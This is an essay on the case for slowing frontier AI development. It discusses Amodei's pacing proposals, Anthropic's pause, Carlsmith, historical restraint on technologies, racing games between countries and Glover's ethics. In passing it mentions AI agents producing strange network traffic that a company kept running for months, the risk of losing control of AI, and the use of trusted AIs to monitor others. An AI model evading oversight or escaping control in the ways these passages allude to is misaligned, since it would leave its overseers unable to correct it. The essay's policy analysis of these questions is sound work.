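Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Suppose the risk is exactly 10% and that a two-year delay postpones every benefit of advanced AI by two years. About 1.5% of people would die while they waited. Someone who counts only people now alive should then accept the delay if it lowers the risk to about 8.6% or less. On the impersonal view, the delay only has to lower the risk by more than the chance of some other catastrophe in those two years, which is 0.2 percentage points if that chance is 0.1% a year. Both reductions are small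 compared with the one Amodei hopes for. The first calculation also overstates what people would lose by waiting, since under his proposal they would keep using the AI they have and progress would continue.

If the delay doesn't change the risk at all, though, it leads to deaths without any benefit. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the time for "operational excellence", better alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him admitting that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside".

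According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has so far used its six weeks to move dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others and revising the data and environments it trains models on. The company also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs matter because a thief who copied the model could ignore every safeguard, but they aren't evidence of whether the model has good goals.

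How much an extra year would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Amodei says the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and he rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If most of the danger comes from carelessness, such as badly designed training or a test environment that leaks, then a year of careful work should remove much of it. The July attack seems to fit this description in part. Mowshowitz doubts that care is enough for superintelligence, and Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, says the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment at that level. If Hubinger is right, researchers would first have to use the time to find a plan, and nobody can promise to do that in a year or two.

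This is a reason to tie the length of a slowdown to results. Amodei's fifth principle does this in outline, because a company could continue once its safety had caught up. His fourth sets a wait of ninety days, which the agency can extend. Companies could comply with that rule even if the evaluators learned nothing during the wait, and the danger would be the same as before.

Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI. That would partly answer the argument from consent, but only if the public can still decide the question being debated. If the companies will build superintelligence regardless, a year of discussion would at best keep people informed.

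### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, published the fullest assessment of restraint six months before Amodei's first essay. He argues that making AI safe takes time at each stage, and that if people move to the next stage too soon, it may kill them. AI systems can do much of the alignment research, but they need time too. He writes that anyone who admits such cases are realistic and still rejects restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die" if survival requires slowing down.

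A stronger objection to slowing down is that the attempt might fail or cause some other disaster. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would restrain AI a good deal as it approached transformative systems, even after counting what present people lose by waiting. But he doubts how well our own civilization would do it. He is therefore most confident that we should build the ability to slow down, in case stronger evidence of danger appears. The employees who signed the July letter asked for much the same thing.

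Controlling computing power is the most effective way to pace frontier AI, because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a specific supply chain. Better algorithms gradually make those controls less effective. Suppose an international agreement covers 99% of the computing power now used at the frontier and a cheat keeps the other 1%. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, after about four years the cheat can do with that 1% what the whole amount does today. Algorithms might improve more slowly under an agreement, but inspectors would find algorithmic research much harder to detect than a large data center.

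Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further progress "green-lighting". A halt is easier to design, because approving a new system requires an international body to judge whether it is safe, and that is hard unless countries share algorithms and other secrets with their rivals. Countries could agree on the halt first and leave approval for later, but if the halt didn't stop all progress, they would soon need a way to approve new systems. This is a practical problem for any prohibition that is supposed to end when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe.

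He worries most about political harms. An authority that can stop AI development everywhere and decide who may continue holds a great deal of power, and the projects it approves may end up in very few hands. Democracies that hold back might also lose ground to authoritarian states. He also worries about a public backlash and the overhang that Bostrom describes.

These drawbacks apply mostly to international schemes. Carlsmith is less pessimistic about regulation within one country, though still fairly pessimistic, and Amodei's five principles are national regulation. They would concentrate less power than a world authority, but they would also slow fewer developers. Unlike I. J. Good's docile machine, which required only one careful builder, a national speed limit works only if every builder outside the country is slow, careful or far behind.

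### Too slow, too fast or too convenient

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who had objected to Bostrom's model, thought even the September essay was far too timid. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his reading, Amodei was suggesting slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

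He objects to the 14-day wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once full self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, whereas six of 90 days add up to about a year and a half, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter because the previous model can keep working during each wait. If it works half as fast as the new one, each 90-day wait delays progress by only 45 days, and six of them delay it by nine months. So the law Amodei wants might provide much of the time he says is necessary, while the 14-day waits in his company's own experiment would provide about six weeks in total.

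Amodei can reply that he presents the 14 days as a first experiment that Anthropic may lengthen. Anthropic had also said earlier that a pause by one company would mostly "change who the front-runner is" (quoted at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes's 2026 commentary on the essay). Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but it is tiny compared with the time that alignment may need, which is the comparison Häggström cares about.

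Others thought Amodei wanted too much, including Ben Goertzel, despite his earlier interest in an AI Nanny. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. As Freedom Bunker reports, he complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with that power could abuse it or use it to protect favored companies. Mowshowitz has the opposite fear, that companies will write empty risk reports and face no consequences. A regulator too weak to worry Le Pogam would probably also be too weak to stop an unwilling company, so the law has to give the regulator real power and let courts and legislators check it.

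Critics from several camps suspect that pacing is good for Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies that can't afford to comply. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, which partly answers the objection, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. A new airliner manufacturer also faces the full cost of safety testing, and few people think it should be exempt.

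Dave Karpf, who often critiques manifestos by technology executives, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow, and preparing to sell shares. In a summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because the threat of serious government penalties backs up bank supervisors. This was a good objection to the September plan, but Amodei largely concedes it in the November plan, where he says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution and asks for regulators who can block a model.

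Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more specific charge that no outsider can check Anthropic's pause, because nobody else saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to start. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in October as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is fairly good evidence that the delay was real and that Anthropic expected it to cost something, but not that six weeks was enough.

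Some people who like the idea of pacing don't know how to do it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using trustworthy AIs to watch the others, which would require a cap on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it is measured in days, but the regulator still has to know which models trigger it.

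### Who can stop a company?

Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says that some people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to describe such a force. They ask who controls the speed of development, rather than calling for a slowdown. They define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference, with consequences for those people if they fail to do so.

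By this definition, warnings and audits are not control. Companies build the systems and decide what to do with them, evaluators can inspect them but can't stop anything, and governments can act only within their borders. Investors could object, but they have mostly bet on speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Leaving that much computing power idle would be expensive for a company that has promised to pay for it.

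They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested the stop, the company should say so. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

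Anthropic's pretraining delay meets some of these conditions. It has dates and a set length, and the company did stop the work. But as far as outsiders can tell, the same people who stopped the work will decide when to restart it. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, while Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators to take no money from the companies they check. OpenAI's history shows why what happens inside a company matters too, since somebody saw strange traffic in May but the company kept running the agents until July.

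For the third question, they propose that companies publish how long a new system takes to build and how long it takes to check. Suppose a company builds a model every 30 days and its evaluators need 45 days to check each one. The evaluators fall another 15 days behind with every model, which adds up to three months after six models. A fixed wait can't solve this if checking keeps getting slower, but everyone could see from the two published numbers how long the wait ought to be.

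A company could publish them on its own, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. This would make a reckless pace visible but wouldn't change it. Giving an outsider the power to stop a model would require a contract, and it would take a law to make every company accept one. Rosenbacke and colleagues defend starting small because almost all of the fifty older safeguards they examined, from referees to second signatures, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

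Most of those safeguards had years to develop, but AI companies may have only months if Amodei's forecast is right. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought in September that a slowdown wouldn't happen, because Donald Trump had refused one and China had dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A company can still stop its own work, but for now only goodwill keeps its competitors from using the time to overtake it.

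## The objection that rivals make slowing pointless or wrong

A developer that slows down has to worry about rivals that don't. Some people conclude that nobody can change the pace of AI. Others say that a country that slows down will let a worse one shape the future, or that a single developer does no wrong by continuing, since somebody else would build the same thing. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

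### Can anyone change the pace?

Mechanize, an American company, wants to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a ship's captain. The stream still reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Their evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. On 14 February 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a people who had developed separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years but, like Spain, had irrigation, tax officials and a professional army.

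Simultaneous invention shows that the world rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have had his process. But simultaneous invention doesn't show what would have happened if both their governments had banned the process. Any list of inventions also leaves out things people could have made but didn't. Grace (2022) gives the example of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

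The example of Mexico supports the other side. Cortés had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. The two societies were on roughly the same path but many centuries apart, so the pace of development can vary enormously.

Barnett and his co-founders also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. They deny only that people can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Most proposals to slow AI ask only for delay, and even a year's delay would affect millions of lives. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if somebody can change when it arrives. The founders say they want it sooner mainly for the cures and the wealth, which are a reason to think speed is good but don't show that it is beyond anyone's control.

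They also claim that technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever we choose. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues instead that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Both sides have commercial interests, since Drago also co-founded a technology company.

### What made restraint hold

Grace lists technologies that people have slowed or given up because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Some of this restraint gave up large potential benefits. Strep A, a common bacterium, killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide while American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Over 25 years that is more than 12 million deaths, though nobody knows how many a vaccine would have prevented. So restraint can last for decades even when it may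 be a mistake.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, the laboratories did.

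The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that increased with the danger. For riskier experiments, biologists had to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and they agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them a few years later when the work proved safer than feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

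Several things helped the halt hold. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. The biologists would have been the first to catch whatever escaped. Most relied on government grants, which they could lose. They were also giving up only some experiments for a short time, and they had planned a meeting to decide how to resume. But the restraint didn't bind everyone. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was building a secret program to make deadlier germs with the new genetics.

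Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer, and without a treaty. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the US Congress has never passed a general ban. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. One reason is that cloning often goes wrong. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep got one live lamb from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried it with people would expect miscarriages and sick babies. Most people also find the idea repugnant, and a scientist who did it would probably lose their career.

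Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic engineering either, though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed not to pursue it. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, other countries didn't rush to catch up, and China sent him to prison.

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning is a real counterexample but think we can learn little about AI from it, because the advantages of cloning would take decades to appear. They have a point, since a country that cloned its best physicist would have to wait twenty years for the clone to grow up, while a company that gets a better AI model can sell it the same week.

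AI shares some of the features that helped the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. A few companies do most of the frontier work, governments can restrict the chips they need, and developers would be among the victims of an accident. But AI developers have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and armies want what they make. The recombinant DNA case is therefore good evidence that developers could observe a short halt with a clear way to resume. Few people want a clone, so human cloning is much weaker evidence that developers could observe a prohibition.

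Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the right test, since nothing else can replace them and many countries built them anyway. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine have them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections, treaties and protection by powerful allies helped to limit the spread. But they didn't stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons, and the leading rivals are the ones that matter most for superintelligence.

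Grace suspects that people who think about AI often treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They dismiss a halt as worthless if it can't last forever, or a law if it wouldn't stop every project. The precedents suggest that commercial and military pressure is strong but limited, so people can sometimes hold it back for months or years.

### Would slowing hand the future to a worse country?

In autumn 2026, neither of the two leading countries, the United States and China, was willing to slow down. Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026), and his government's 2025 AI plan had already called winning the race imperative. Alberto reported that China had also dismissed the idea of a slowdown.

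On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss a promise to slow down, though it isn't itself such a promise.

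The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. People who want their country to race usually assume four things:

- Somebody could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everybody else.
- It matters enormously which country gets that power.
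- A rival is already racing or soon will be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with two countries that can each race or hold back. The table shows what one country gets in each case, first on the racing view and then after each of their three revisions. The payoffs are symmetric for the other country.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
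|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous for both | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning also brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

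Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that this understates the danger. A country in a hurry might lose control of its AI or use it to seize power over everyone. A frightened rival might start a war, perhaps a nuclear one, to stop that country. Society might also collapse under repeated disruptions, or people might gradually hand control to machines because their competitors had done so. Better alignment would directly solve only the loss of control over the AI, and the other problems also require laws, treaties and time. The value of a race therefore falls from 2 to 1.

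Even with this revision, each country still does better by racing. It gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back. Both therefore race and end up worse off than before. The danger changes the decision only if it also makes racing alone unattractive.

The third row lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leading model or attack the data centers that run it. An intelligence explosion could give one country a huge lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race.

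Only the last row gives each country a positive reason to hold back. That row is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country does best by doing what its rival does, so its choice depends on trust. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this figure is just an illustration. The last row is also the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that cooperation will work well, which supporters of racing doubt.

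In a simpler game from Grace, the level of danger alone can change whether a side should build AI. Each side has ten units to lose, and building costs one unit. If either side builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed. If everyone survives, a side that built alone takes the other's ten units. At a 50% chance of destruction, each side should do whatever the other does. Below 45%, a side should always build, and above 90%, it should never build.

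These thresholds are high because, in this game, losing to a rival is as bad as extinction. Many people would rather live under a bad government than not live at all, and they should be less willing to race. Suppose that a future led by our own country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the rival will race whatever we do. If we race too, our chance of winning if extinction is avoided rises from 30% to 60%, but the risk of extinction rises from 10% to 25%. With these invented figures, racing is better only if a future led by the rival is worth less than about 0.55.

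Someone who expects the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship may reasonably want to race, but someone who expects the future under the rival to be four fifths as good as the future under us shouldn't. People outside the United States and China, whose future is also at stake, may see less difference between the two countries than Americans or Chinese do.

It also matters whether the rival will race whatever we do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country which races gives its rival a reason to race, so believing in a race can start one. In 2025 they said no race had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. Their evidence is now more than a year old, and both governments have since taken superintelligence more seriously. But if American leaders would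 slow down if not for China, Chinese leaders are, as Grace points out, in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

A country could also try to stop its rival with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that countries sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, so that nobody dares to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time but don't know whether it is wise. If developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. A government might also bomb the wrong data center.

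They are more confident about cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to some extent during the Cold War. Countries could start by working together on safety methods or on preventing misuse, neither of which requires a speed limit. A limit would require inspections, and large data centers are fairly easy to find. But inspectors might learn secrets that help their own side, and severe economic sanctions may be the only penalty that countries could agree on in advance.

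### "If I don't, someone else will"

A company can't sign a treaty, and its managers may think their own restraint would change nothing. Politicians have made the same excuse for selling weapons. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that if Britain stopped supplying arms, somebody else would supply them.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but he knows that another chemist will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same, so we should hesitate before accepting the excuse. But he thinks that anyone who judges actions by their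 results will find the excuse hard to answer.

He separates the claim that an action makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. The first often rests on an illusion of scale. Saving one life in a famine is worth just as much as it would be if nobody else were in danger, but it can feel hopeless because millions are starving.

Small harms can also add up. In Glover's story, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody would notice that share by itself.

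Suppose a laboratory's pause would delay superintelligence by one month. About 5 million people die in a month, or roughly 0.06% of humanity. On the person-affecting view, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If two years of safety work would lower the risk by five points and every month contributes equally, one month lowers it by about 0.2 points, which saves about 17 million lives on average. A one-month pause can therefore be worthwhile even if the whole job takes two years.

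Safety research might instead resemble an election, in which an extra vote changes nothing unless the result is very close. If researchers need exactly two years to solve a problem, one extra month may achieve nothing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the puzzle such cases raise, in which many people together do harm although none of them seems to make a difference alone. But nobody knows how long alignment will take. If the researchers are equally likely to need any number of extra months from one to twenty-four, a single month has a 1 in 24 chance of being enough. With a five-point reduction at stake, the expected reduction is again about 0.2 points.

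A pause can do harm if it changes who launches first. If the laboratory leads by less than a month, pausing for a month lets a rival launch first. If the rival's launch would carry a 12% risk and the laboratory's 10%, the pause adds two percentage points of risk, ten times what the month of research removes. But a laboratory with a three-month lead could pause for one month and still launch first. The objection therefore holds only when the pause is longer than the lead and the rival is more careless.

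Laboratories are poor judges of whether their rivals are more careless than they are. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that developers with good intentions shouldn't hold back too much, because well-funded developers with worse intentions are already pursuing AGI. But every laboratory can believe this about the others, and if three laboratories race because each thinks it is the most careful, at least two are wrong.

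Glover also tells the scientist to look at the side effects of taking the job. He could do more useful research elsewhere. If he refuses on principle, he may make the work less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job, he might find it hard to live with an elaborate justification for something he would normally condemn. One person's choice can also start a spiral, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it.

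All of these apply to an AI company. Its engineers could spend the month on safety, and its managers could argue for a law without rivals pointing out that they are breaking the rule they propose. One company's pause might make the next company's pause easier to defend to investors. A spiral could also run the other way if rivals saw the pause as a chance to win and worked faster. Glover admits that people can rarely predict where a spiral will start or how far it will go.

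He accepts the excuse when the side effects don't outweigh it. He imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no chance of other work. The head of a leading AI company is in a very different position, because people all over the world notice what such a person does, and former employees of these companies can usually find other work.

### Slowing alone, slowing together and seeking agreement

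Some people think a developer should stop even if stopping achieves nothing. Glover calls this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. The argument from consent leads to a similar rule, because endangering people without their agreement is still wrong even if a rival would do it anyway.

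Glover objects that other people may suffer if we keep our own hands clean. He uses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a passing traveler shoots one himself. Glover thinks the traveler should accept. A company that builds superintelligence to keep a worse company from building it first could claim to be in the same position. But the company is only guessing what its rival will do, whereas the traveler knows what will happen if he refuses. The captives also beg the traveler to accept, while most Americans in the surveys wanted AI to go more slowly.

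If only consequences count, a company has a duty to slow down on its own when it can use part of its lead to work on safety, or when its rivals are about as careful as it is. It also has this duty if it thinks its own launch would probably kill everyone, since no rival could do much worse. The duty is weaker for a country, because governments owe their citizens protection, and Glover warns that a state that disarms alone may be destroyed, however noble its reasons. But a government can still refuse to build a system it expects to lose control of, because that system wouldn't protect anybody.

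The duty to slow if others do is much easier to defend, because once the nearest rivals have stopped, a developer can't say that somebody else will build the system anyway. Fairness supports it too. The philosopher David Lyons imagined eight men pushing a car up a hill when six would be enough. Glover thinks a man who stops pushing treats the others unfairly because they have to push harder, while a person who doesn't vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for a Pomona College ethics course, answers that many people think it is unfair not to do your part even if nobody else has to do more.

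A developer that keeps going while others pause is unfair even by Glover's stricter test, because it gains from their restraint and leaves them with a worse choice between falling behind and giving up the pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, it would still gain by cheating, so the others need inspections as well as its promise. The duty to join a pause also means little unless the developer names its conditions. If it requires every laboratory on Earth to stop first, it will never stop. It could instead name its three closest rivals and an inspector, which would give those rivals an offer they can accept.

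A government that believes both sides would be better off if both held back has a duty to seek an agreement, even if it distrusts its rival. Both would be better off in all four versions of the game, including the one that supporters of racing start from. Talks don't require anyone to slow down first, so a government gives up far less by talking than by pausing alone. If it says "we would slow down if China did" but never tries to find out whether China would, China isn't really what prevents it from slowing down.

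The duty doesn't bind people who think a slowdown would be bad even if everyone joined it, for example because they put the risk close to zero and care most about the patients who would die waiting. Their objection is about the value of speed and doesn't depend on rivals. Others fear that a rival will use negotiations to gain time. That fear is a good reason to keep working during the talks and to insist on inspections before stopping, but not to refuse to talk.
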